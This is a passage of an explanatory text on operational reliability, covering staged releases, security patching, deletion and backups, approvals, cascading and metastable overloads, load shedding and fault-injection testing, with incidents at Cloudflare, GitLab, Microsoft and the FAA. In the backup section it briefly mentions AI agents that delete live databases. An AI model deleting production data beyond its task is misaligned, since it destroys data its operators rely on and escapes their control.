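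Cloudflare (2025) describes an outage on 5 December 2025 that began with an attempt to protect customers from a serious, newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular set of tools for building websites. To catch attacks that used the flaw, Cloudflare had to examine larger requests, and it released that change in stages. Engineers then noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger requests. They didn't need the tool at the time, so they turned it off through a settings system that sent the change to every server within seconds.

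The off switch made the servers skip a rule that ran a second set of rules. Engineers had used the switch several times before, but never on a rule of this type. The older version of Cloudflare's software skipped the rule correctly but then looked for its results, which didn't exist, and returned an error to the visitor. The outage lasted from 08:47 to 09:12 and affected customers with about 28 percent of Cloudflare's web traffic. That is equivalent to about 7 minutes of a complete Cloudflare outage, and releasing the change to 1 percent of those customers first would have reduced it to about 4 seconds.

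After its November outage, Cloudflare had already promised to release settings changes in stages, but it hadn't finished the work. It has since built a tool called Snapstone, which packages a change to settings or data, releases it gradually, monitors the measurements, and rolls the change back automatically if they get worse. Cloudflare reports that teams used to stage settings changes inconsistently because it took each team a lot of effort. A team that finds a dangerous setting can now use Snapstone to give it the same protection as code.

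Cloudflare says Snapstone would have caught the November fault while it affected only a small percentage of traffic. The claim is plausible because the faulty file crashed programs immediately. Staged releases can still be frequent. In one week, Cloudflare started more than 50 releases of the system that runs customers' programs, many of them overlapping. Each release went to free customers first and the most critical groups last.

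In the three outages, the faulty code had been in place for two weeks at Google, almost five months at CrowdStrike and many years at Cloudflare before unusual data triggered it. A staged release of the code couldn't have caught these faults unless the code was also tested with that data, so data changes need to be released in stages too.

Companies skip those stages because some data is useful only if it arrives quickly. But few updates need to reach everyone within seconds, and even CrowdStrike could have tested its update on 1 percent of its customers' computers for ten minutes before sending it to the rest. The payment service's analysts make 40 edits in a working day, or one every 12 minutes, and they could combine these into hourly releases that each take half an hour to spread. An edit would then arrive about an hour late on average, which would do little harm on an ordinary day.

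### Urgent security fixes

Waiting is riskier when the change fixes a security hole that attackers know about. But patching can also break systems, as the US National Security Agency (NSA) found in November 2026, when its internal classified network failed during maintenance. Matishak (2026), in *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions*, reports three days of disruption after the agency patched PHP, a widely used programming language. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said that some systems did "not come back up when you patch them as expected."

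Matishak's *NSA Net, agency's classified internal network, faces unspecified disruptions* reports that the NSA told staff to arrive at staggered times, because tens of thousands of people logging in together would have strained the network further. One source said the network had been unstable for weeks, so the patch may not have been the only cause. The NSA mentioned only "scheduled routine maintenance" and hasn't disclosed whether it tried the patch on a few machines first. If it didn't, a small first stage might well have helped, since a machine that fails to restart is easy to notice.

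The pressure to patch quickly has grown because AI systems now find flaws much faster. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to join 3,000 of its own staff in repairing flaws found by Anthropic's Mythos model. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that staff can't always test every update fully, because there are so many and attackers can exploit the flaws in the meantime. If each patch has a 2 percent chance of breaking something, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one of 100 patches will.

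It is less clear how many recent outages came from patches. In *Incidents in the news*, Hochstein (2026) listed nine outages from that week and found explicit reports of security patching only for the NSA outage. Bank of America's chief executive later blamed recent banking glitches on real-time security patching, according to Betz's *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (2026). It is also unknown whether AI found the PHP flaw, according to Matishak's *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*.

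A company can choose its pace by comparing the cost of waiting with the cost of a faulty patch. Let a be the chance per day that an attacker uses the hole, H the loss if he does, q the chance that the patch breaks the service, and C the cost if it breaks everywhere. Spending t days on a staged release is worthwhile if

a × H × t < q × C.

This assumes that the stages catch a faulty patch before it does much harm. Suppose that for the payment service H is $10 million, C is $2 million and q is 2 percent, so the right side is $40,000. If attackers are already using the hole against similar companies, a might be 5 percent. Each day of waiting then costs $500,000, and the release should take less than two hours. If the hole is obscure and difficult to use, a might be 0.01 percent. A day of waiting then costs $1,000, and the release can take up to 40 days.

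These probabilities are guesses, but the two values of a differ by a factor of 500, so even rough guesses can separate urgent patches from routine ones. The estimate of a also needs updating once a software maker publishes a patch, because attackers can then compare the old and new versions to find the hole. AI makes this faster, so an obscure hole may become urgent within two days.

Even the urgent case leaves time for a first stage. Releasing the patch over one hour costs about $21,000 in added risk and avoids most of the $40,000. The order may need to change, however, because an ordinary release starts with the least important machines, and an urgent patch should go early to the ones that strangers can reach from the internet. A few of those can get the patch first as a test while the rest keep running the old version.

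The company can sometimes reduce the risk while it tests the patch, by blocking the kind of request that exploits the hole or switching off the vulnerable feature. Cloudflare was offering its customers this sort of temporary protection when it caused its December outage. Such protection is also a change to a running system, so it needs at least a short first stage.

### Deletion and backups

Rolling back a program restores its old version but not the data that the new version erased, so programs should delay permanent deletion. When a clerk deletes a shop's records, the payment service can hide them immediately and erase them 30 days later. If she leaves the shop's number blank and hides the records of all 20,000 shops, their owners will complain within minutes, and staff can restore everything with one command.

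The delay between deleting data and erasing it permanently has to be longer than people take to notice a loss. A missing tax record may go unnoticed until the next spring. The person who deletes the data also shouldn't be able to shorten the delay, because then a thief, or a hurried administrator who needs disk space, could set it to zero. But keeping deleted data puts privacy at risk. A thief could steal customers' details a month after they asked the company to erase them, so sensitive data needs a shorter delay or stricter access during it.

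Delayed deletion also can't help when a command erases the files underneath the database. GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, lost data this way late in the evening of 31 January 2017. An engineer was trying to repair the link between the live database and its standby copy. He meant to clear the standby's data directory but ran the command on the live server. He stopped it within a second or two, but only about 4.5 of some 300 gigabytes remained.

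GitLab had several ways of making copies, and nearly all of them failed. The standby was already empty. The daily backup program had been failing because its version didn't match the database's, and the receiving mail system had rejected the emails reporting this. GitLab hadn't turned on its cloud provider's disk snapshots for the database servers. It recovered most of the data from a snapshot that the same engineer had happened to take for a test about six hours earlier. The site was down for most of the next day while GitLab copied the data back over slow disks. GitLab lost about six hours of changes to the database, including some 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. The code in customers' projects survived because GitLab stored it separately.

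Even a working standby copy can't replace a backup, because it repeats every change to the live database, including deletions. Backups have to keep older versions of the data, going back further than the time it takes to discover damage. If a faulty program corrupts records for three weeks before anyone notices, two weeks of backups will all contain corrupted records.

Backups also need their own credentials. In 2014 an intruder got into the cloud account of Code Spaces, another company that hosted software projects, and demanded money. When the company resisted, the intruder deleted most of its data and its backups, which were accessible from the same account, and the company closed. The live system should be able to add new backups but not change or erase old ones. Erasing them should require a separate account held by different people. These restrictions protect against intruders, administrators'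 mistakes, and AI agents that delete live databases, which a later section covers.

GitLab's experience also shows why a company should test its backups by restoring them. A report that the backup program ran is weak evidence that the backup is usable, since the program may have saved an empty file. Each week, the payment service could restore the previous night's copy to a spare machine and check that the number and total value of payments match the live records. A fault in the backups could then go unnoticed for a week at most.

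The test should also measure how long a restore takes. If the database holds 10 terabytes and the disks can copy 200 megabytes a second, copying alone takes almost 14 hours. How much data the company loses depends on how often it makes backups. With one backup a night, it could lose the records of up to 2 million payments. If it also saves a log of changes every five minutes, it would lose at most about 7,000.

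The test has to be isolated from the live system. In November 2026, according to Hochstein, programs at the recovery site of Workday, which provides payroll and personnel software, unexpectedly wrote to the live databases and left them inconsistent. One of the reports he lists traced the outage to a backup test. If the recovery site has no credentials to write to the live databases, a mistake in the test can't damage them.

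### Prompts and approvals

Many programs ask "Are you sure?" before they delete something, but this protection weakens with use. Suppose an administrator deletes 20 things a day and three in 1,000 deletions are wrong. She sees about 5,000 prompts a year, and "yes" is the right answer to all but 15 of them, so she soon learns to press "yes" without reading.

A confirmation prompt may not help even a user who reads it. It can catch a slip, such as a click on the wrong button, but if she thinks the live database is the test one, she will confirm the action. GitLab's engineer intended to delete a directory but didn't realize which server he was on, so he would have said yes to a prompt asking whether to delete it. GitLab later planned to make its servers' command lines easier to tell apart.

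A useful prompt therefore shows the fact that the user may have wrong. It might show that the command will erase the live database, which holds data for 20,000 shops and recorded its last payment two seconds ago, and ask the user to type the database's name. Users would still get used to this prompt if it appeared 20 times a day, so the program should reserve it for rare and serious actions. For other actions, delayed deletion is better because people can correct their mistakes after they notice them.

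There is some evidence that people pay attention to warnings that are usually right. In 2013 Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt published a study of more than 25 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users ignored fewer than a quarter of the warnings about malicious software and fraudulent sites, but they ignored about 70 percent of Chrome's warnings about faulty certificates, which were often false alarms. Firefox users ignored only a third of certificate warnings, however, so a warning's design probably matters as well as its accuracy.

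A second person can catch a wrong belief because she may not share it, but only if she sees what the action will do. Amit Shah, who runs the AI company InstaLILY, told Forlini that the person approving an AI-recommended patch "sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches." An approver who sees only the text of a delete command is in the same position. The payment service should show her how many shops the command will erase and how many shops a command like it usually erases. If she sees that it will erase 20,000 shops instead of the usual 1, she is unlikely to approve it by accident.

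The two people should also get their information separately. If the administrator wrongly tells her colleague that the server is a test machine and he approves on that basis, his approval does not catch her mistake. He should look up the server himself. The system also has to enforce the approval, or people will skip it when they are tired and in a hurry, which is when they most need it.

### Undoing and compensating

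Some actions can't be truly undone. An undo returns the system to its earlier state, as when staff restore hidden records. *Compensation* is a new action that makes up for some of the harm. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described a formal version of it in their 1987 paper *Sagas*. They divided a long job into steps and paired each with one that would counteract it. If the fourth step fails, the system counteracts the third, second and first, in that order. They noted that this doesn't necessarily restore the original state, because other programs may have acted on the results in the meantime.

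The payment service can undo a mistaken refund only until the money leaves. If it sends refunds to the bank at once, staff who refund $5,000 by mistake have to ask a stranger to return it, and he may already have spent it. If it holds refunds for the nightly order, staff have until evening to cancel the mistake. Bithumb could reverse most of its mistaken bitcoin credits because they had not left the exchange. A designer should therefore put the irreversible step last and leave a wait before it, at least for large amounts. The wait delays honest customers' refunds by up to a day, so the company may prefer to send small refunds at once and accept the loss when one is wrong.

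Compensation can go wrong too. Suppose a faulty program charges 1,000 customers twice, and a clerk starts a program to refund them. If the refund program stops halfway and she restarts it from the beginning, 500 customers will receive two refunds. The program should give each correction its own number and skip any number it has already paid.

Leaked secrets are the hardest mistakes to undo because nobody can take back what a stranger has read. If the payout key appears in a public file for ten minutes, deleting the file is not enough, because someone may have copied the key. The company has to assume that someone did, have the bank cancel the key, and issue a new one, which makes any copy useless. It also has to check every order sent since the leak. This remedy doesn't work for information that can't be replaced, such as a patient's medical history.

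## Keeping part of the service running under overload

Rolling back a bad change removes the fault, but an overloaded service can stay down afterward. A brief fault in one small part can cause overload, because that part's work moves to the other parts while clients still waiting for a response resend their requests.

### How a small fault spreads

Suppose each of the payment service's four regions runs at 80 percent of its capacity at the busiest time of day. If one region fails and the other three take over its shops, each of them has to run at

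80 × 4 / 3 = 107 percent.

None of the three remaining regions can handle the load, so another fails, and the load on each of the last two rises to 160 percent of capacity. The whole service goes down although only one region had a fault. Engineers call this a *cascading failure*.

A *load balancer*, which shares out requests among servers, can make an overload spread faster. It regularly sends each server a test request, called a *health check*, and stops using any server that doesn't answer in time. A very busy server can miss the deadline just as a broken one does. Removing it sends its work to the others, which may then miss their own deadlines.

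Retries add more work. A program that gets no answer usually tries again, which is sensible if a message got lost. But a payment passes through a chain of programs. The shop's terminal calls the region's entry server, which calls the payment program, which calls the fraud check, which calls a lookup program, which asks a database for the card's history. Suppose the database stops answering and each of the five callers makes up to four attempts before it reports a failure. Every attempt near the top of the chain sets off four at each step below it, so one payment can become

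4^5 = 1,024

database queries. The real number is usually lower, because callers near the top give up before those below have finished. If only the terminal retries and the other programs pass the failure straight back, the worst case is four queries.

### An overload that outlasts its cause

In *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021), Nathan Bronson and colleagues describe a kind of overload that persists after its trigger is gone. The trigger pushes a system into a state where it does almost no useful work, and a feedback loop keeps it there. They call this a *metastable failure* and regard the loop as the root cause, since many different triggers can start the same loop.

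Suppose the fraud check can score 100 payments a second, in the order they arrive, and shops send 60 new payments a second at peak times. A terminal that gets no answer within five seconds tries again, making up to four attempts in total. A fault then freezes the fraud check for ten seconds. In that time, 600 new payments join the queue, along with 300 retries from terminals that have already waited five seconds. When the check starts working again, it has 900 requests to score, which will take nine seconds.

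The fault is over, but every request now waits longer than five seconds. By the time the check answers, the terminal has given up and sent another request, so the answer is useless. Every payment soon goes through all four attempts, and the shops send

60 × 4 = 240

requests a second to a program that can handle 100. The queue grows by 140 a second and reaches about half a million within an hour. The service completes no payments at all, even though its capacity is well above the 60 payments a second that it needs to handle.

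Restarting the fraud check empties the queue, but the terminals are still sending 240 requests a second, and within four seconds the wait is too long again. The service can recover on its own if new payments fall below 25 a second, which may not happen until late at night. Otherwise engineers have to make the terminals retry less or make the check skip requests whose terminals have given up.

Before the fault, this system was in what Bronson and colleagues call a vulnerable state. It worked normally, but a large enough trigger could start the loop. To be safe from the loop, the fraud check would need capacity for 240 payments a second, four times its normal peak load. Few companies want to pay for that, so many systems run in a vulnerable state all the time.

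### The Microsoft 365 outage of 12 November 2026

Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations, failed around the world on 12 November 2026, and most users couldn't reach their mailboxes until the next day. In its final report, Microsoft (2026) attributes the failure to a defect in Windows on its *gateway* servers, which carry users' connections to email and many other services. According to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), a fix written only for these servers introduced the defect in July.

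The defect involved a *lock*, which lets only one processor core at a time use some shared data while the others wait. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, explains that under heavy load, competition for the lock used up a server's processor time and memory. The problem is worse on newer machines, which have more cores. Microsoft had run its load tests mostly on weaker machines with fewer cores, so the fix passed and then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

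Three ordinary conditions then coincided. About 15 hours before the outage, traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting program, had automatically moved from another gateway to the one that Exchange used. Nearly 14 percent of that gateway's capacity was out of service, so each remaining server carried about 16 percent more. (Microsoft attributed this to an unrelated fault the day before in its preliminary report, and to planned maintenance in its final report.) Then North America reached its daily peak. Microsoft says that the gateway could normally have handled all three together and that they caused an outage only because of the defect.

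When a server stopped responding, the gateway sent its traffic to the servers that still worked, and the extra load triggered the same defect in them. Infoblox's *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (2026) traces the spread using traffic records from many broadband providers. Exchange traffic collapsed in Santiago and Chicago at 17:33 to 17:34 UTC and in most of the United States and Canada within eight minutes. London, Brazil and India followed by 17:52. More than 80 percent of the gateway's servers eventually stopped responding, and an hour after the collapse began, total Exchange traffic was down 84 percent. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026) gives the official start of the outage as 16:20 UTC, so some users probably had trouble for an hour before the collapse.

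Microsoft divides its network into partitions to keep a failure inside one region, but the partitions didn't stop this one. The most likely reason is that the automatic redistribution sent traffic across their boundaries. Exchange failed in India at almost 11:30 p.m. local time, so local demand is unlikely to have overloaded the servers there.

Users' devices kept trying to connect. Infoblox found about 73 percent fewer responses from Exchange than expected, and up to 68 percent more connection attempts. That increase is far less than thousandfold, although these records don't include retries between Microsoft's own programs. But if only a fifth of the servers were working, it would have given each of them about eight times its usual number of attempts.

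This made recovery slow. Waiting traffic overwhelmed servers as soon as they restarted, and Microsoft's automatic recovery wasn't designed for such a broad failure. The usual rollback tools couldn't quickly reverse a change that was months old, so engineers wrote an update that restored the earlier code. They began installing it at 07:20 UTC on 13 November and brought servers back in batches. Exchange traffic started to recover at about 11:20, and webmail was back to normal worldwide by 14:17. The incident ended at 16:10, according to Office Watch.

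Infoblox is only partly right to call this a metastable failure. Exchange stayed down all night even after the American peak passed and Teams moved to another gateway, as it would in a metastable failure. But the defect was also still in the servers, so the traffic records can't show whether the waiting clients alone would have kept a repaired gateway down.

Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive could switch to other routes, but Exchange had too much traffic to do the same. *Microsoft Outage* (Tsai, 2026) collects news reports of the effects, including doctors who couldn't send patients important updates about their medication. Even a second route that could handle only 5 percent of Exchange's traffic could have carried the most urgent email if Microsoft had reserved it for hospitals and emergency services.

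### The air-traffic network

A day later, a flood of connection attempts disrupted air traffic across the United States. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded with a nationwide *ground stop*, an order that keeps aircraft from taking off. Scribner (2026), in *What we know about what caused the FAA's nationwide ground stop*, describes such orders as rare.

Hochstein puts the flood at 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, or 200 to 250 a second. An ordinary web server can handle that rate, so the network must have had parts with much less capacity. *Router In Arkansas Sparked FAA's Nationwide Ground Stop* (King, 2026) reports that badly configured new equipment had overwhelmed slower, older systems.

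The FAA's head later told Congress that the trouble began with a new router on a flawed fibre-optic line in El Dorado, Arkansas (Scripps News, 2026, *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic across the US*). A contractor instead blamed incompatible routers (Scripps News, 2026, *Contractor reveals what triggered nationwide FAA ground stop*). These explanations can all be true. A line that keeps failing and recovering can make routers reconnect each time and announce every change to their neighbours. If that happened here, configuring routers to ignore an unstable link for a few minutes might have kept the fault local.

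### Defences and their side effects

The most direct defence is *load shedding*, which means refusing some requests early so that the service can answer the rest in time. The fraud check could cap its queue at 300 requests and refuse any others immediately. Accepted requests would then wait at most three seconds, well within the terminal's limit. After the ten-second fault, the check would waste three seconds on old requests before doing useful work again.

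Refusing a request also takes work. If it takes a tenth as much as scoring a payment, 1,000 requests a second would use up the check's whole capacity even if it refused them all. The entry server should therefore refuse excess requests before they reach the programs that do more work. It should also work out each request's priority itself, from the type of request. If each team labels its own requests, every team has a reason to mark them urgent, and so does an attacker who can set the label.

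Limiting retries weakens the feedback loop in which failed requests lead to retries that add to the overload. A *retry budget* might allow one retry for every ten new requests, so that 60 payments a second produce at most 66 attempts instead of 240. During a brief fault, however, some payments will fail that would have succeeded on another attempt.

Clients should also wait a random time before they retry. If the terminals of all 20,000 shops lose their connection at the same moment and each reconnects exactly five seconds later, the service receives 20,000 requests in one second. It can handle 100 requests a second, and new payments take up 60 of those. That leaves room for 40 reconnections a second, so they need to be spread over more than eight minutes. Some shops would wait much longer than the original fault lasted. Random delays only spread out a burst, so they don't fix a lasting overload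 in which new customers keep arriving.

A *circuit breaker* makes a program stop calling a part that keeps failing. If half of the last 20 calls to the fraud check fail, the payment program could stop calling it for 30 seconds, then send one test request and resume if it gets an answer. This gives the check time to recover, but it can turn a partial failure into a complete one. Suppose the card histories are split among four databases and one breaks. About a quarter of calls fail, and a single breaker set to trip at 20 percent would cut off the three working databases too. Each database therefore needs its own breaker.

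Attackers can also trip a breaker on purpose. A thief could do this by making the fraud check fail, so while the breaker is open, the payment program should apply the same restrictions as in any other failure of the check.

Spare capacity works best if it is already running. A service that must survive the loss of one of its four regions has to keep each region below 75 percent of capacity in normal operation, so it needs a third more machines than its peak load requires. Starting extra machines only after a region fails would be cheaper but riskier, because the program that starts them may depend on the failed region, and many other customers of the same cloud provider may want machines at the same time.

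Idle machines look wasteful, so people find uses for them. At Microsoft, the Teams traffic and the missing 14 percent both reduced the same gateway's reserve just before the daily peak. The payment service should keep one running total of its reserve and postpone maintenance whenever something else has used it. Extra capacity may only delay the failure if a defect like Microsoft's gets worse as load rises.

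After a failure, the service should readmit its clients gradually. The entry server could pass on 80 requests a second at first, tell the other clients when to retry, and raise the limit as long as answers arrive in time. Microsoft's engineers did something similar by hand. According to the statements Tsai collects, they isolated some servers, restarted them, and sent traffic back to see whether the servers stayed up.

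It is better to readmit whole customers than a random share of requests. If a payment takes five requests and the entry server admits each with a probability of one half, only

0.5^5 = 3 percent

of payments succeed on the first try, and most of the work goes to waste. If it admits every request from half of the shops, half of the payments succeed. The side effect is that someone has to decide who waits. Microsoft started with Asia Pacific and then Europe, where much of the working day would otherwise have passed without email.

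### What the payment service should drop first

The designer should settle the order before an overload, because engineers won't have time to debate it during one. A function should go early if an hour without it does little harm and stopping it frees a lot of capacity. For the payment service, with illustrative shares of the load, the order might be:

| Order | Function | Share of load | Effect of stopping it for an hour |
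|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sales reports and bulk searches | 20% | Shops see their figures late |
| 2 | Registration of new shops | 5% | A few shops start an hour late |
| 3 | Refunds | 5% | Customers wait, but most refunds can still go out that night |
| 4 | Payments that need the full fraud check | 30% | Shops lose many sales |
| 5 | Small payments on known cards | 30% | Shops lose nearly all their remaining card sales |
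| Last | Payments already under way, payment records, refund ceilings, monitors and staff logins | 10% | Records become unreliable and nobody can repair the service |

If one region fails and the load on the others rises to 107 percent of capacity, dropping reports and bulk searches lowers it to about 85 percent, and no shop loses a sale.

The list is only useful if the functions don't depend on each other. If the refund program uses the search function to find the original payment, switching off search also stops refunds. Priorities can also change during the day. The nightly instruction to pay the shops can wait at noon but becomes one of the most urgent jobs shortly before the bank's deadline.

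### When to stop completely

Graceful degradation is justified only if the remaining protections are good enough for the functions that still run. During Microsoft's Outlook outage, a feature that removes malicious emails after delivery ran late because it lacked new information about threats, according to a summary of the final report quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026). Some users who clicked a link that Microsoft couldn't check may also have seen an option to skip the check, depending on their organisation's policy. Offering that option may be reasonable for a small shop, but a bank should probably block the link, since criminals can read about an outage in the news and send malicious emails while it lasts.

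The payment service should also keep its fraud check running during an overload, and refuse payments that need the check when it lacks the capacity to run it. Switching the check off would free capacity to accept more payments, but a thief could then overload the service on purpose to avoid the check.

Refunds are an easier case. If the program that enforces the ceiling of $300,000 an hour breaks down, all refunds should stop, because delaying them until the evening does very little harm, while one faulty program could pay out millions without the ceiling. Payments should stop too if two databases disagree about which ones have gone through, because each new payment may add another record that staff have to correct.

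It makes little sense to keep a particle accelerator's beam running with half its protection, because the beam could still do serious damage, while stopping it means losing only some measurements. Each proton beam in the Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, stores about 360 megajoules at its design strength, as much energy as 85 kilograms of TNT. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) describes protective systems that can abort the beam, cut the power or discharge the magnets when the machine approaches the limits of safe operation. One of the detectors, ATLAS, has a safety system that works independently of the normal controls and can override them.

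The calculated limits can also be wrong. In September 2008 an electrical fault in the collider released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel. Sakharov notes that the flow was well above the worst credible case in an earlier risk analysis. A system should therefore stop some way short of the calculated limit, especially if nobody has tested that limit.

A stop can also apply only to new work, as in the FAA's ground stop. The FAA held back departures and let flights already in the air continue, because aircraft at the gate can wait safely but those in the air still need controllers and working communications. The payment service can refuse new payments and finish those it has started. A customer can pay in cash if the service refuses her payment, but she may pay twice if it charges her card and stops before confirming the payment to the shop.

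## Testing whether the protections work

Most protections rarely run. When a payment program refuses new payments but finishes those already under way, it is running code that it may not have used for a year. Customers use the ordinary path through the program 2 million times a day, so someone soon notices a mistake there. A mistake in the code that handles a missing fraud score can stay hidden until the fraud check fails and the service needs that code.

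### Code that runs only after an error

*Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) examines a random sample of 198 serious failures that users had reported in five popular systems that store and process data on many machines. It classes 48 of them as catastrophic because all or most users lost access or data. Developers had designed all five systems to survive broken machines, so there should have been very few catastrophic failures.

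In 92 percent of the catastrophic failures, the first fault was survivable and the software reported it as an error, but the code meant to handle the error was wrong. The same was true of only 25 percent of the other 150 failures.

Many of the mistakes were very simple. In 35 percent of the catastrophic failures, the *handler* (the code that runs after an error) did nothing except perhaps log the error, shut everything down for an error that didn't warrant it, or was left unfinished with a note such as "TODO". One handler with such a note brought down a cluster of 4,000 machines. In another 23 percent, running the handler once would have exposed the mistake. The rest were harder to foresee. In one case, a single computer with faulty memory reported almost every block of data it read as corrupt, and the storage system marked the good copies as lost without checking them.

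Yuan and colleagues then wrote Aspirator, a program that searches code for the simple patterns. In nine systems, most of which already used other checking tools, it found 121 bugs and 379 bad practices, and raised 115 false alarms. Developers confirmed or fixed 143 of the 171 problems reported to them. One empty error handler contained the comment "Will never happen", but a number growing too large could trigger the error and cause data loss. The team also ran Aspirator on its own code and found five empty handlers.

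The 92 percent figure needs some care because one system, HBase, supplied 21 of the 48 catastrophic failures, and the sample leaves out many failures caused by wrong settings, which users tend to report elsewhere. The study shows that in systems built to survive ordinary faults, the worst remaining failures usually involve a bad handler. It doesn't show that most handlers are bad, because the sample also leaves out every error that a handler dealt with correctly.

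Later studies suggest the same, though they did not repeat that measurement. *What bugs cause production cloud incidents?* (2019), on serious incidents at Microsoft Azure, attributes 31 percent of the bugs to faulty error handling. In *Understanding Exception-Related Bugs in Large-Scale Cloud Systems*, Chen, Dou and colleagues examined 210 bugs in how six systems report and handle errors, and found that 74 percent affected availability or data integrity. Only about 7 percent of the code in a dozen such systems relates to reporting or handling errors, so a team can test that code thoroughly without testing everything. Ordinary problems that a tester can imitate, such as a network error or a damaged file, exposed more than half of the bugs.

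Existing tests seldom check whether the protections work. *If At First You Don't Succeed, Try, Try, Again...?* (Stoica, Sethi and colleagues, 2024) looked at retries in eight applications with thousands of automatic tests each. Close to 10 percent of the tests ran code that could retry, but hardly any of them produced an error that would trigger a retry. The researchers built a tool that forces errors into those tests, and also asked the language model GPT-4 to read the source code for retries with no delay or no limit. The forced errors exposed 42 real bugs, with 21 false alarms. GPT-4 found 79 real bugs, with 60 false alarms, for about $8 per application. Only 20 bugs were found by both methods, so using both makes sense. GPT-4 mostly missed retries in very long files, which newer models handle much better.

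Language models can also write missing error handlers. *Retrofitting Code Using LLMs to Support Exceptional Behavior* (2026) proposes giving a model tests that specify how existing code should behave after an error, and having it add code that passes them. Whoever writes the tests then still makes the important decisions, such as whether to refuse a payment when there is no fraud score.

### Breaking things on purpose

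*Fault injection* means deliberately causing a fault to see how a system responds. Netflix made the practice famous around 2011 with Chaos Monkey, a program that switches off randomly chosen servers during working hours, when engineers are available to fix any problems.

Suppose the payment service's engineers want to know what happens when the fraud check goes down. They need to write down what they expect before the test, because people who hope for a pass can explain away almost any result afterwards. Small payments on known cards should go through, all other payments should be refused within two seconds, and an alarm should reach the engineer on duty within a minute. Normal service should return within two minutes of the check's restart.

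Then they choose a setting where a bad result can't do much harm. The first trial runs on a test system with a copy of yesterday's payments, so no money moves. If that goes well, they repeat it on the live service for 1 percent of the shops in one region. Those 50 shops together make about 35 payments in ten minutes. The trial ends automatically after those ten minutes, or sooner if the service refuses payments that it should accept. The switch that ends it must not depend on the fraud check.

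The engineers break one thing, confirm that it is broken, and compare the results with their prediction and with the shops outside the trial. They must also check the records the service leaves, because a program can report success when it has failed. In *Beyond Fixed Fault Models*, De Rosa, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) put 122 faults, one at a time, into OpenStack, software for running a cloud service. After each one, they checked whether the customer got an error message, whether the logs contained warnings, whether the faulty code had run, and whether the new virtual machine and its disk worked. In the part of OpenStack that runs virtual machines, 7 of the 23 faults from a fixed catalogue caused silent failures, in which OpenStack reported success but had delivered something unusable.

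De Rosa and colleagues also had two language models write faults. On 20 functions that all three methods altered, the catalogue's faults caused seven silent failures and one crash at start-up. One model's faults caused two silent failures and six crashes, and the other's caused four silent failures and five crashes. The numbers are small, but a team that practised only on the AI-written faults would spend much of its time on failures it would have noticed anyway.

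If the trial succeeds, the engineers extend it to more shops, then to the busiest hour, and then to partial faults such as slow responses. A fraud check that takes six seconds to respond can do more damage than one that is off, because terminals time out after five seconds and retry. The test machines should also match the live ones. Microsoft's load tests missed the Exchange defect because they ran mostly on machines with fewer cores.

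A *drill* tests people in the same way. An engineer might have to restore last night's database by following the written instructions while the colleague who wrote them watches in silence. In a drill such as Cloudflare's, where staff practised emergency access, the organisers should record how long each person took to get in and how many failed.

### What a pass shows

Passing a test shows only that one version of the system, at one level of load, survived one fault. Even if a fallback works in all of 20 trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. To show that the rate is at most one in 1,000, the team needs about 3,000 trials without a failure, under conditions that resemble real emergencies.

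A test can also pass for the wrong reason. In 57 of De Rosa and colleagues' 122 runs, nothing visibly went wrong. In six of those, the faulty code never ran. In the other 51 it did run, but the results don't show whether OpenStack tolerated the fault, whether the test didn't use whatever the fault had damaged, or whether the altered code did the same thing as the original.

Breaking one thing at a time misses combinations. Yuan and colleagues found that 77 percent of their 198 failures needed more than one event, such as a restart followed by a write to a file, and that the order usually mattered. If a tester has 50 kinds of event to choose from, there are

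50 × 49 × 48 = 117,600

ordered sequences of three different ones. At a minute each, trying them all would take 82 days. Yuan and colleagues suggest working backwards instead, by starting from each handler and constructing a test that makes it run. This finds handlers that are wrong, though it can't find the errors for which nobody wrote one.

An attacker won't choose faults at random, so the team also needs people who try to cause the worst combination on purpose, as the testers did with DARPA's helicopter. Accidents aren't fully random either, because real faults often reach several parts through something they share. The simulator behind *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems* (2026) doesn't reproduce this because it breaks parts independently of one another, which the paper lists as a limitation.

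### Backups that fail together

Suppose a main system and its backup each fail once in 1,000 *demands*, meaning occasions when someone needs them to work. If their failures are independent, both fail on the same demand once in a million. Now suppose that 5 percent of each system's failures have a cause that stops both. The chance of losing both becomes

0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² = 0.000051,

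or about once in 20,000. If each of the payment service's 2 million daily payments is a demand, it loses about 100 payments a day instead of two.

Nearly all of that risk comes from the shared causes, so adding a third system that shares them would make almost no difference. Reducing the shared part from 5 percent to 1 percent would lower the risk to about once in 91,000. But testing can't easily establish the 5 percent figure because joint failures are rare, so designers usually have to estimate it from experience with similar equipment. The figure can be far too low when both systems run the same program, because every failure caused by a defect in how the program handles a particular input is then shared.

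British air traffic control had this problem on 28 August 2023. An airline had filed a correct flight plan from Los Angeles to Paris, and a European system had added waypoints (named positions along the route) before passing it on. A program at NATS, the company that guides aircraft over the UK, then looked for the point where the flight would leave British airspace. It skipped the nearest candidates because they weren't in the airline's original plan. The next one was Deauville in France, whose code is DVL. The original plan contained DVL, but there it stood for Devil's Lake in North Dakota.

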